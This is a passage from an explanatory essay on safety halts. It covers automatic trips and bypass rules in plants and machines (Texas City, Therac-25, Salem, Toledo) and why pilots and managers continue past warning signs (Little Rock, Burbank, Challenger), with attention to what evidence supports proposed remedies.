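Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines install systems that detect an unstable approach and alert the crew, which they think could be the most effective single measure. Honeywell's SmartLanding, for example, gives spoken alerts when an aircraft is too high, too fast or wrongly configured. Airbus's runway overrun prevention system estimates where the aircraft will stop and warns the pilots if the runway is too short.

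Such alerts address some of the problems in the survey. A junior pilot may be reluctant to contradict a senior captain, but a recorded alert plays regardless of who is in command. It can also repeat until the pilots correct the problem, whereas most crews make spoken checks at one or two set heights. Airlines can get part of this benefit without new equipment by requiring one pilot to say "stable" or "unstable" on every approach. When pilots speak only if something is wrong, silence may mean that all is well, that nobody was looking or that somebody was afraid to speak.

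The surveys did not test whether automatic alerts change what crews do. Blajev and Curtis reason from ground proximity warnings, which they say pilots can respond to quickly and predictably. The pilots of flight 8303 at Karachi heard 16 of these warnings before touchdown, and none led them to climb away. That crew was an extreme case, and an alert may work better on pilots who are undecided. But the crew also had several warnings at once, two of them with the same chime, and a button that silenced the sound without correcting anything, so another alert might have achieved very little.

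An alert set to airlines' current criteria would sound on about one approach in 25, mostly before landings that would have gone well. Pilots would probably learn to ignore it and land, so before installing the system, an airline should decide which deviations really require a go-around.

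## Automatic shutdowns in plants and machines, and how they are cleared

Equipment in a refinery or a radiation clinic can often halt the process itself, whereas the warnings on flight 8303 relied on the pilots to act. A trip is a shutdown that a machine starts without human approval when a measured value crosses a limit. People still decide where to install trips, when to disable them and what must happen before a restart, and these decisions can undo the protection.

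### How a trip works

A trip needs a sensor, a logic unit and a device that carries out the halt, usually a valve or an electrical switch. On a tank that might overflow, the sensor measures the level, the logic unit compares it with a limit, and a valve closes the feed pipe. All three have to work, so if each works 99% of the time, the trip works about 97% of the time (0.99^3).

A plant's control system already measures the level in a tank and adjusts a valve to keep it about half full. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdowns, or trips, in the process industries, generally calls for the trip to be separate from the control system, because otherwise one fault can disable both. If the level sensor sticks at 50%, for example, the control system will keep letting liquid in, and a trip that relies on the same sensor will not stop it.

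Designers often install several sensors and combine their readings by majority or other voting rules. In the table below, each sensor has a 1% chance of reading high when the level is normal and a 1% chance of reading normal when the level is high.

| Arrangement | Chance of a needless trip | Chance of a missed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either of which can trip | 2% | 0.01% |
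| Two sensors that must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Three sensors, of which any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three sensors do well on both counts only if they fail independently. If a technician makes the same mistake when setting up all three, they will all be wrong.

### Texas City: no trip where the tower needed one

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They overfilled it, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The account below follows *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

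The tower was 170 feet tall and separated a flammable petroleum liquid into lighter and heavier parts. Liquid entered about halfway up, a furnace heated what collected at the bottom, and a valve let the heavier parts out to storage. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. One alarm was set to sound at 7.6 feet and a second, on a separate switch, at 7.9 feet.

The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 and stayed on until the explosion, but the second never sounded. The crew stopped when the gauge read 99%, which should have meant about nine feet, but the tower held 13. They left the day shift a one-line note in the logbook.

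The day operator restarted the feed at 9:51 with the outlet valve closed because he took a hurried instruction to mean he should not send the heavy liquid to storage. For the next three hours, liquid went in and almost none came out.

| Time | Level on the operator's screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
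| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge measured level by how strongly the liquid buoyed up a weight. Once the liquid completely covered the weight, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the furnace heated it. The operator therefore saw the reading drop slowly, as he expected during a start-up.

At 12:41 the pressure rose. The crew blamed overheating, released some of the pressure and turned the furnace down. The operator also began to open the outlet valve, and liquid finally started to leave the tower at 12:59. This made things worse at first, because the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The liquid in the tower expanded and began to boil, so its surface kept rising even while more liquid was leaving than entering. At 1:14 it spilled into the pipe at the top, and its weight forced open three relief valves. About 51,900 gallons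 flowed towards a drum with an open chimney. The drum's high-level alarm failed, liquid shot out of the chimney, and the vapour exploded at 1:20. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

The written procedure called for a gauge reading of 50%, an outlet valve under automatic control, and heating by no more than 50°F an hour. The crew filled the tower past the top of the gauge, kept the valve closed under manual control, and heated the liquid by 73°F an hour. The only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and BP sent no replacement.

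This was not unusual, as the liquid had risen beyond the range of the gauge in 15 of the 19 start-ups over five years. Crews kept the tower too full because a low level could reduce the flow of liquid through the furnace and set off a trip that cut its fuel. The trip kept the furnace from overheating, but it would also have interrupted the start-up. No trip protected the crews against overfilling the tower.

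The CSB notes that procedures are the least reliable kind of safeguard, and suggests automatically cutting off the feed when the level is high. During the first hour or so, the level rose by about 38 feet an hour. If a separate sensor at 20 feet had controlled the feed valve, the valve would have closed at around ten in the morning, three hours before the explosion. The 20-foot setting is a guess, but almost any setting in the lower half of the tower would have closed the valve more than an hour before the explosion.

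A trip connected to the existing instruments might not have helped. The second alarm switch failed that night, so a trip that depended on it would have failed too. The gauge set off the first alarm at 3:09 a.m., and a trip at that level would have stopped the feed then. But crews regularly filled the tower past that level and would have wanted to disable the trip at every start-up. BP needed to fix the procedure as well as add a trip.

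In 1994, staff at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a tower for several hours with its outlet shut, and the resulting release exploded. The British safety regulator recommended automatic devices to prevent overfilling and addressed the lessons of the accident to the whole industry, including BP.

A hold point that required one working level gauge would also have stopped the start-up before it began, if someone had enforced it. Staff had reported the level gauge as faulty, and the glass window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years. In its preliminary findings, CSB (2005) concluded that BP should not have started the tower.

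### Therac-25: one key to resume

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated these accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account, and is based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

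The machine could halt itself in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset it completely. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for "proceed", and continue with the same settings. The machine forced a suspend only after five of these resumptions.

Operators got used to pressing P. *The Operator Interface*, a companion piece to Leveson and Turner's article, describes a clinic that had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her training had also led her to believe that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

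In July 1985, the machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a woman's treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to continue, and did so again after each new pause until the machine suspended treatment. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. The manufacturer, AECL, later estimated that the woman had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

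In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. She pressed P to continue the treatment. The code meant the dose was either too high or too low, but no document at the clinic explained this. The radiation had probably overloaded the sensors, so a huge dose looked like a tiny one. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient, who had felt the first burst and was getting up to find help. The second burst hit him as he got up, and he died five months later.

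A compulsory suspend would have spared this man the second burst but not the first, which lasted less than a second. It might have made more difference in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, where the operator also pressed P and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads in two roughly equal bursts instead of the prescribed 86.

Making a machine harder to reset does not ensure that anyone finds the fault. At Hamilton, the machine suspended treatment and was back in use the same day. At Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the error and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found no such fault, and the clinic resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

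This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once. The operator was able to reconstruct exactly what she had done, which probably saved lives. She and Hager worked out that the error appeared when she corrected a typing mistake quickly. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if she changed from X-rays to electrons in that time, part of the software did not register the change.

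In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to turn pauses for dose-rate faults into suspends. AECL instead cut the number of permitted resumptions from five to three. After the Tyler accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on the change, and the final repair plan of July 1987 made every dose-related interruption a suspend. AECL also added an electronic circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

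An older model, the Therac-20, shows how much that independence matters. It had the same software error that killed patients in Texas, but separate circuits protected against it. At the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses, sometimes three times a week when new students were using the machine. The staff had put up with these halts since acquiring the machine, and a physicist there, Frank Borger, traced them to the error only after hearing about the accidents in Tyler.

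### Salem: a restart before anyone understood the fault

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two large switches called trip breakers supplied the power that held the control rods above the reactor core. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop and stop the nuclear reaction. In February 1983, the protection system signaled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator happened to shut down the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, which worked because the manual control had an additional way of opening the breakers.

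The reactor had shut down, so the staff didn't notice that the automatic trip had failed. They restarted the plant. Within days the protection system sent the signal again, and both breakers stayed closed again. The operators shut down the reactor by hand, and a closer look at the records afterward revealed the first failure.

The first time, the staff had apparently checked that the reactor was off and what had disturbed it, but not whether each safety device had worked. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required every nuclear plant to have a written procedure for a post-trip review. Before a restart, qualified staff must reconstruct the sequence of events from the plant's records and compare it with how the plant should have behaved. The procedure must state who does the review and what makes a restart acceptable. If the staff cannot identify the cause, a separate group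 must assess the event.

This last requirement addresses a problem that further testing can't solve. The engineers at Tyler looked for a fault before the machine went back into use, but treated their failure to find one as a reason to resume. Under the nuclear rule, an unexplained trip leads to more scrutiny. That scrutiny can keep a healthy plant shut for longer. However, a second group may decide that a restart is safe without a full explanation, for instance because a new independent safeguard covers the possible causes.

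### Toledo: 3,712 alarms

Unlike the operator at Texas City, who had too few signals, operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had too many alarms before a fire killed two workers there on 20 September 2022. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* reports 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, about one every 12 seconds. At 30 seconds per alarm, an operator would have needed about 31 hours to read and judge them all. The CSB calls this an alarm flood, meaning more alarms than the operators can manage, and found that it contributed to delays and mistakes.

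The trouble had begun the day before, when water collected in a drum and liquid overflowed into other equipment, according to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*. At 3:20 a.m. on the 20th, an emergency relief valve opened. At 8 a.m. it opened again, and a second valve also opened and began to vibrate. Inspectioneering's *BP's Toledo Refinery Hit by Multiple Problems, Leak Before Fire, Agency Finds* (2023) reports that vibration in the pipes caused a leak of 63,625 pounds of naphtha, a flammable liquid, which the emergency team isolated.

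CSB's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023) reports that at about 6:09 p.m. naphtha began to fill a drum that normally held only fuel gas. The naphtha overflowed into pipes leading to boilers and furnaces, which began to smoke. Two workers released the drum's contents onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire. Insurance Journal (2024) puts the release at over 23,000 pounds and the damage at about $597 million.

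Nearly 15 hours passed between the first opening of the relief valve and the naphtha reaching the drum. A halt condition for such a day could count events instead of relying on one alarm. It might require the crew to begin shutting down a unit if its relief valve opens twice in one shift, or if, for half an hour, alarms arrive faster than the operators can answer them. The second condition would justify a shutdown because operators who can't read their alarms no longer know what state the plant is in. California's refinery rules give operators authority to shut down a process, but that authority is hard to use when the important alarm is one of thousands.

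Any such condition has to apply early, because an orderly shutdown needs the operators' attention and sets off more alarms. A crew that is already overwhelmed may carry it out badly.

Part of the solution is to rely less on human decisions. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists preventing liquid overflow among its main safety issues, 19 years after a tower was overfilled at Texas City. Chemistry World reports that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not developed new safeguards. An automatic cut-off that kept naphtha out of the fuel gas would not have required anyone to notice the right alarm.

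The other part is to have fewer alarms. If a pump stops, the operator may get separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and a falling level, although the first one explains the rest. The refinery's new operator, Ohio Refining Company, has since revised its alarm rules. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the company now records every control desk that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes and assigns remedies. The CSB has closed its recommendation. The count is a useful check, but staff could lower it by silencing alarms they need.

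### Rules for a bypass

Silencing an alarm is one kind of bypass, the deliberate disabling of a trip, alarm or interlock. (An interlock prevents an action until some condition is met. For example, it can keep a beam from starting while a door is open.) Some bypasses are necessary. Technicians may have to disconnect a sensor to test it, and a low-flow trip would prevent a pump from ever starting, because there is no flow until the pump runs. IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if an analysis shows that other measures provide enough protection.

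The person who approves a bypass should understand the hazard and should not be responsible for getting the unit running. At Texas City, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there wasn't time before the start-up, then initialled the form himself to certify that the checks were complete. Nobody called this a bypass, but the unit started with most of its alarms untested.

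A bypass also needs an expiry time, after which the unit stops unless someone approves an extension. Every new shift should receive a list of the bypasses in force. A temporary check that replaces the lost protection should continue until someone has shown that the repair works. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL told hospitals to visually check the position of the machine's turntable before each treatment. It dropped this check after modifying some switches, and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000, even though it had never reproduced the fault. In the 1987 Yakima accident, the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, which the visual check might have caught.

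Whatever replaces a trip must also work as fast as the trip did. At Texas City, the tower took hours to fill, so a person with a reliable gauge and the authority to close the feed valve could have replaced an automatic cut-off. A person could not have replaced a trip on a Therac-25, which delivered its overdose in under a second. A person who stands in for a trip also needs a halt condition, such as stopping the feed if they have to leave or the gauge fails.

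Operators need to know why a control has been disabled, because they may well restore it if they see no good reason for the change. In April 1986, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the Therac-25's "up" key and tape its contacts open, because editing with that key had led to the Tyler overdoses. The letter did not mention the defect or the danger. The FDA demanded a new letter because it thought the first made the inconvenience seem more important than the need to disable the key.

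### When needless trips are dangerous

Many engineers distrust trips because a needless one forces a restart, and restarts are hazardous. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of operations and found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal running. The CSB cites industry guidance that gives a figure of five times.

If Amoco's ratio applies to each day and a start-up takes one day, a needless trip adds as much risk as nine days of normal running. One such trip a month would raise the plant's overall risk by about 30%. In the expected-loss rule, this added risk is part of *C*, the loss from halting. A trip that guards against a minor hazard and often acts for no reason could therefore make a plant more dangerous. The furnace trip at Texas City did some harm without acting, because crews overfilled the tower to avoid setting it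 off.

Needless or disruptive trips are a good reason to improve the design of a trip, but not to leave a deadly hazard without one. Designers can make needless trips much rarer by requiring a majority of three sensors to detect the hazard, and they can also make each trip less disruptive. For example, a cut-off that closes only the feed to a tower leaves the rest of the unit running for a while, so the crew can resume without a full start-up if the alarm was false. Where stopping one part endangers another, the trip can start a sequenced shutdown.

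Plants should also record the cause of every trip, so that engineers can repair shutdown systems that trip needlessly before crews start to bypass them. Entries marked "no fault found" should stay open. The Chicago clinic would have made that entry for every fuse that blew in the time it had owned its Therac-20.

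## Why people continue past warning signs

An automatic trip covers only the hazards that somebody chose to measure. To halt for any other hazard, people must abandon a plan while they are carrying it out. They often carry on even once the signs favour a different course. Psychologists call this plan continuation. Much of the research concerns pilots, partly because cockpit recorders preserve what airline crews said in the minutes before an accident.

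### What plan continuation is

*Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) describes plan continuation as deciding to "go" in a "no go" situation. The term describes the behavior but doesn't explain it. In the database example, the engineer who sees that twelve records are missing might let the script continue for several reasons, each with a different remedy.

| Reason | What she might think | What could help |
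|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost reasoning, which treats effort already spent as a reason to go on | "We've been copying for five hours." | Let someone who has just arrived decide |
| Confirmation bias | "They'll be test accounts," so she checks only the test accounts | Make her look for a real customer among the twelve |
| Over-reliance on automation | "The script would have stopped if it mattered." | Tell her what the script doesn't check |
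| Knowing rule-breaking | "The rule says stop, but nobody will mind." | Review every breach |

If she is busy preparing to switch the website, she may also notice the mismatch without having any of these thoughts or asking whether the switch should still happen. This is the simplest form of plan continuation because nobody reconsiders the decision, whereas the Macondo crew reconsidered theirs and then explained away the pressure reading.

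Some researchers call the tendency to continue past warning signs "plan continuation bias". Saying that a crew continued because of a bias towards continuing is circular, so the research is useful only if it identifies what causes the behaviour.

### Where the 75% figure comes from

Writers on aviation safety often repeat that 75% of "tactical decision errors" in accidents are plan continuation errors. The figure is based on errors identified by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The NTSB examined 37 cases from 1978 to 1990 in which it had carried out a major investigation and cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It identified 302 errors, including 51 tactical decision errors in 25 of the cases.

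The 75% comes from NASA researchers Martin, Davison and colleagues (1998), who later sorted those errors and reported that about three quarters were decisions to continue despite cues that suggested a change. Their paper, *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, has the same main title as Orasanu and Martin's. Three quarters is about 38 errors, or one in eight of the 302. The figure is a share of one kind of error, so it doesn't mean that plan continuation caused 75% of accidents.

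The NTSB's definition also made a high share likely, because it counted any failure to change course in response to a signal, or to heed a warning that suggested a change, as a tactical decision error. The individual cases are more informative than the percentage. Captains who were flying the aircraft made 26 tactical errors by failing to act, and 16 of those, spread over ten accidents, were failures to go around.

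### Little Rock, 1999

In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) reviewed NTSB reports on the 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that the NTSB attributed mainly to the crew. For each accident, they asked why any airline crew with only the information this crew had might have made the same mistakes. Berman and Dismukes wrote in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation that plan continuation was apparent in at least nine of the 19 accidents.

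One of them was the crash of American Airlines flight 1420 on 1 June 1999. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* records that the flight left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, at about 10:40 p.m. with 145 people on board. It was more than two hours late. The table mostly follows Dismukes (2009), *Human Error or System Error*.

| Time | What the pilots learned | What they did |
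|---|---|---|
| 10:54 p.m. | The airline's dispatcher reported storms to the left and right, but Little Rock was clear | Judged from radar that the storms were about 15 miles from the airport and that they had time to land |
| 11:39 | The wind had shifted, and an alert gave different winds at three places on the airfield | Asked for a runway better aligned with the wind |
| After 11:39 | The turn towards that runway pointed their radar away from the airport for seven minutes | Tried to land before the storm arrived |
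| 11:44 | They could no longer see the airport | Asked for an instrument approach, and for a short one |
| 11:47 | The wind was from 350° at 30 knots, with gusts of 45 | Misheard or misread the direction, and lowered the wheels |
| 11:50 | Heavy rain hid the runway, which then reappeared | Landed |

The 11:47 wind report should have ended the approach. The new runway, 4R, pointed to about 40°, so a 45-knot gust from 350° met it at an angle of 50° and produced a crosswind of about 34 knots (45 × sin 50°), which was above the airline's limit. The first officer read the direction back as 030°, which would have meant a crosswind of only about 8 knots, within the limit, and the controller didn't correct him.

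The pilots had discussed whether they could legally land in the reported winds but, according to Dismukes, never discussed abandoning the approach. Near the ground, the first officer thought about telling the captain to go around, but if he spoke, he was too quiet for the captain to hear. By then a go-around would have taken them through the thunderstorm. Ten minutes earlier, they could probably have turned away and waited, or flown to another airport.

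On American Airlines Flight 1420, the first officer lost his place in the landing checklist while lowering the wheels and forgot to arm the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after touchdown and make the brakes more effective. The captain didn't notice. The aircraft ran off the runway and hit a lighting structure 24 seconds after touching down. The FAA's *American Airlines Flight 1420, N215AA* states that the captain and ten passengers died.

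*Attempted Landing in Bad Weather, Failure to Deploy Spoilers Cited as Causes* reports the official findings that the crew failed to discontinue the approach after severe thunderstorms had reached the airport area and failed to make sure that the spoilers had extended. Fatigue and the stress of trying to land in those conditions were contributing factors.

### Weak signs that arrive one at a time

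The dispatcher's message supported landing, came early and was easy to understand, while the evidence against landing came later and in pieces. No single wind report made clear that the storm had arrived, and the pilots' radar didn't show some of what they needed to know, such as the winds inside the storm. Dismukes counts nine pieces of information in the 11:39 alert alone, more than most people can hold in mind at once.

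Whether people combine pieces of evidence can greatly change what they conclude. Suppose a crew starts with a 5% belief that the storm has reached the airport, then hears five independent reports, each twice as likely if the storm has arrived as if it hasn't. Each report should double the odds, so together they raise the odds from 1:19 to 32:19, a probability of 63%. A second crew that hears the same reports but starts again from 5% each time, forgetting the earlier reports, will never put the probability above 10%.

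Real wind reports overlap, so five of them provide less evidence than this calculation assumes. Even so, people can respond sensibly to each new sign and still miss what the signs mean together. Expectations make this worse, because someone who believes the storm is still miles away is less likely to notice signs that it is closer.

### More work and less time to think

Controllers brought Southwest Airlines flight 1455 in to Burbank, California, too high and too fast on 5 March 2000. According to Berman and Dismukes, at 1,000 feet it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at more than three times the desired rate. The captain thought he could still land safely. He called for the wheels and flaps in quick succession to slow the aircraft, and later said he had not known how fast it was going. The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits, but said nothing because the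 captain was already doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft landed at 182 knots and crashed through a fence at the end of the runway. Two passengers were seriously injured.

The pilots had no instrument that showed whether they would be able to stop. The energy the brakes must absorb rises with the square of the speed, so at more than 40 knots above its target speed, the aircraft had over 60% more of this energy than planned. The pilots had to judge the effect from their speed, height, descent rate and the length of the runway, which was much shorter than those they were used to. They had to do this while trying to rescue the approach, which took up the attention they needed to judge whether the rescue would work.

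Berman and Dismukes call this "snowballing workload". An overloaded crew continues by default, because abandoning a plan takes a decision. Tiredness probably adds to the problem. In the NTSB's 37 cases, pilots who had been awake longer than the median time made more tactical decision errors. Flight 1420's pilots had been awake for more than 16 hours.

Radar data also suggest that pilots are less willing to change plans near the end of a flight. In 1999, Rhoda and Pawlak of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied aircraft arriving near Dallas and found that pilots became more likely to fly through a thunderstorm instead of around it as they got closer to the airport (summarised in Orasanu, Fischer and Davison, 2002, *Risk Perception*). This fits the theory, but the explanation could be simpler, since an aircraft lined up with a runway has fewer ways around a storm.

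### Past success

A pilot who has often flown close to storms without trouble will tend to conclude that doing so is safe. If each approach carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, a pilot has about a 98% chance of making 200 of them without an accident (0.9999^200). Those 200 successes prove very little, because even if the risk were 1 in 67, the pilot would have about a 5% chance of completing them all safely.

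Colleagues' experience has the same weakness, because they have mostly been lucky too. Dismukes and his co-authors argue that pilots unconsciously adjust their sense of risk to match these successes, which would help explain the normalization of deviance among airline crews.

Abandoning a plan also means a sure loss, such as a delay, extra fuel or missed connections, while continuing carries only a small risk of an accident. Research on choice finds that people often accept a small risk of a severe loss to avoid a sure minor one. When Orasanu and her colleagues asked pilots at a large US airline which risks came to mind, 79% of the answers concerned physical danger, but the pilots said that risks to schedules, costs and careers affected their routine decisions more often.

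### Two scenarios on paper

Orasanu and colleagues observed these decisions without waiting for an accident by giving airline pilots two unfolding scenarios and asking them to think aloud. In one, the flight was already four hours late and the pilots might meet windshear (a sudden change in wind) on take-off. In the other, it was Christmas Eve, bad weather was delaying the landing, and the destination airport would soon close for the night.

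In the take-off scenario, 64% of pilots chose to go, while in the landing scenario, 66% chose to divert to another airport. Those who took the riskier option rarely ignored the danger, and about 90% added precautions, such as using full power for take-off or asking controllers for priority.

Only 41% of the pilots made the same choice, cautious or risky, in both scenarios. If their choices in the two scenarios were unrelated, about 46% would have done so by chance (0.64 × 0.34 + 0.36 × 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence of a reckless minority who always continue. Rosser's *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes* examines how pilots' attitudes contribute to accidents, but it is impossible to tell from accidents how many pilots with the same attitudes turned back.

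Pilots also read the same facts differently. Those who chose to take off emphasised that the storm was behind them and still eight miles away, while those who waited emphasised that it was getting closer. In the landing scenario, 68% of the pilots who eventually diverted had considered it at the first stage, compared with 30% of those who continued. Thinking about the alternative early may make it easier to choose later. But pilots who were already inclined to divert would also think of it sooner, and the two explanations can't be separated from the study's data.

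Written scenarios leave out most of the workload, the fatigue and the real consequences of a wrong choice, so they are better evidence of how pilots interpret ambiguous signs than of what those pilots would do at the end of a 16-hour day.

### Challenger: who has to prove what

One pilot who chose to take off told the researchers, "Nothing has come up that would make me decide not to make the departure." The pilot had treated taking off as the default and required evidence to decide against it. The same thing can happen between organisations, so that people who want to stop have to convince those who want to continue.

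On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA managers in a teleconference against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was much colder than for any previous launch, and the engineers feared that the rubber rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal in the hot gas. They couldn't prove it, because no shuttle had flown in such cold and the evidence from earlier flights was mixed. Hot gas had leaked past the rings most severely on the coldest launch so far, but it had also leaked on a warm day.

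NASA's managers challenged the Thiokol engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled the engineers and recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice.

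When evidence is thin, whoever has to prove their case will lose. Before the Challenger launch, nobody could show whether the O-rings would fail or hold, and NASA left it to the engineers to prove that they would fail. If NASA had required proof of safety instead, the same data would have delayed the launch.

Suppose the engineers' evidence had supported a one in ten chance of disaster. That would not have been proof of danger, but under the expected-loss rule it would have been far more than enough to justify waiting. Demanding proof raises the threshold for stopping from a small probability to near certainty.

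A limit written in advance largely answers an objection NASA could raise, that engineers always have some doubts and no shuttle would ever fly if every doubt had to be disproved. If the launch rules had forbidden flights in weather colder than any the seals had been exposed to, the engineers would only have had to point to the forecast, and the managers would have had to argue for an exception.

This problem appears on a smaller scale in the NTSB's 37 cases. Other crew members failed to challenge at least 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors, compared with 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. The investigators often couldn't tell whether the colleague had missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet. However, pointing out a skipped checklist is easier than arguing that the captain should abandon a landing that may still turn out well.

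### The flights nobody investigated

Studies of accidents leave out the crews who continued and landed safely. Orasanu and Martin concede that they can't know how often crews did so in very similar circumstances. A crew that goes around can't have a landing accident on that approach, so almost any set of landing accidents after bad approaches will consist of crews who continued. About 97% of crews on unstable approaches land anyway, so the decision to continue doesn't show what made the accident crews different.

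Dismukes and colleagues cite an analysis of some 16,000 airline flights, in which about 1%, or around 160, arrived too high or too fast and landed from an unstable approach. The Burbank landing had the same basic problem. They also note that other aircraft may have landed or taken off without difficulty a minute or two before an accident. These successes don't make it safe to continue, but they suggest that investigators should look at what pilots normally do as well as at the crew that crashed.

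Incident reports include flights that ended safely. *Weather-Related Decision Errors* (2000) analysed 276 reports of bad-weather encounters that crews sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The frequency of plan continuation errors differed significantly between private flights, small commercial operators and airlines. The errors were also related to pilots' experience, poor visibility and conflict within the crew, though the relevant factors varied with the type of flight. Such reports leave out flights on which the pilot noticed nothing wrong, because that pilot had no reason to write one.

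A study by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, came closer to a fair comparison. It used 491 accident and incident reports to compare pilots flying by sight who continued into cloud with those who landed as a precaution or otherwise avoided the weather. Unlike earlier studies that sorted flights by outcome, it found few significant differences between the groups. Like the pilots' inconsistent choices in the two scenarios, this suggests that pilots who press on aren't a distinct type.

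Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. Orasanu and her colleagues cite two studies of private and small commercial flights. One found plan continuation errors in 62% of bad-weather accidents, and the other found them in 35% of incident reports about weather decisions. The rate may be higher for accidents because continuing made a crash more likely, but analysts may also be more willing to call a decision an error when they know that the aircraft crashed.

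Dismukes and his co-authors tried to avoid hindsight by considering only what each crew knew at the time. But they still knew how every flight had ended, and they chose which signs to connect. Their claim that almost any experienced crew would have been vulnerable is plausible, but they didn't test it by putting other crews in the same situations. A stronger test would give experienced pilots the Little Rock information in the order the crew received it, without revealing the ending, and count how many turned away.

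### Which remedies have been tested

The best experimental evidence here concerns forgotten steps, such as arming the spoilers. Dismukes's *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* describes a laboratory study in which people answered blocks of test questions. The computer sometimes interrupted one block with another, and participants had to remember to return to the unfinished block afterwards.

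| What the computer did | How often people went back |
|---|---|
| Interrupted without warning | 48% |
| Paused for four seconds at the start of the interruption | 65% |
| Showed a reminder for those four seconds | 65% |
| Announced the end of the interruption | 90% |
| Paused for 8 to 12 seconds before the next block | 88% |

A short pause helped as much as an explicit reminder at the start, and a clear signal at the end helped most. This supports pausing after an interruption before moving to the next step. But the participants intended to return to the unfinished block, so the experiment doesn't show that a pause would make people reconsider a plan they want to complete.

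The evidence for training is weaker. In 2002, Orasanu and her colleagues wrote that two large US airlines had courses on managing risk and error, but that such courses typically relied on instructors' expertise and intuition because good data were lacking. Training pilots to escape windshear has been credited with a fall in accidents. However, it teaches them to respond to an emergency they have recognised, and the pilots at Little Rock never recognised that they should abandon the approach.

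Berman and Dismukes recommend that crews agree in advance on what would show their assumptions were wrong and whether they would find out in time. They also want airlines to publish the criteria for a stabilised approach as firm rules and to collect data on how often crews break them. These proposals match the suspected causes well, but neither the 19-accident study nor the scenarios tested whether crews would follow such limits under pressure.

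A halt condition that counts events, as one at the Toledo refinery might have done, could also deal with warning signs that arrive one at a time. For example, an airline might tell crews to stop the approach and hold clear of the weather after the third report of worsening wind, even if each report is within limits. The pilots could keep the count on paper so they wouldn't forget it. The rule would cause some false halts, and the airline would have to set the number using data from ordinary flights.

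Better displays could show pilots how quickly a storm is approaching, but Orasanu and Martin warn that pilots may use them to fly closer to the limit, as some people reportedly drove faster once seat belts became compulsory. The evidence for this effect is disputed, but the possibility is a reason to measure what pilots do with a new display as well as whether they understand it.

Airlines could test many of these remedies in the simulators they already use for training. They could randomly assign half the crews to agree before the descent on a limit for turning away, then give every crew the same slowly worsening weather. Some sessions should include weather that stays safe, to measure false halts as well.

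## Who may stop the work and who may restart it

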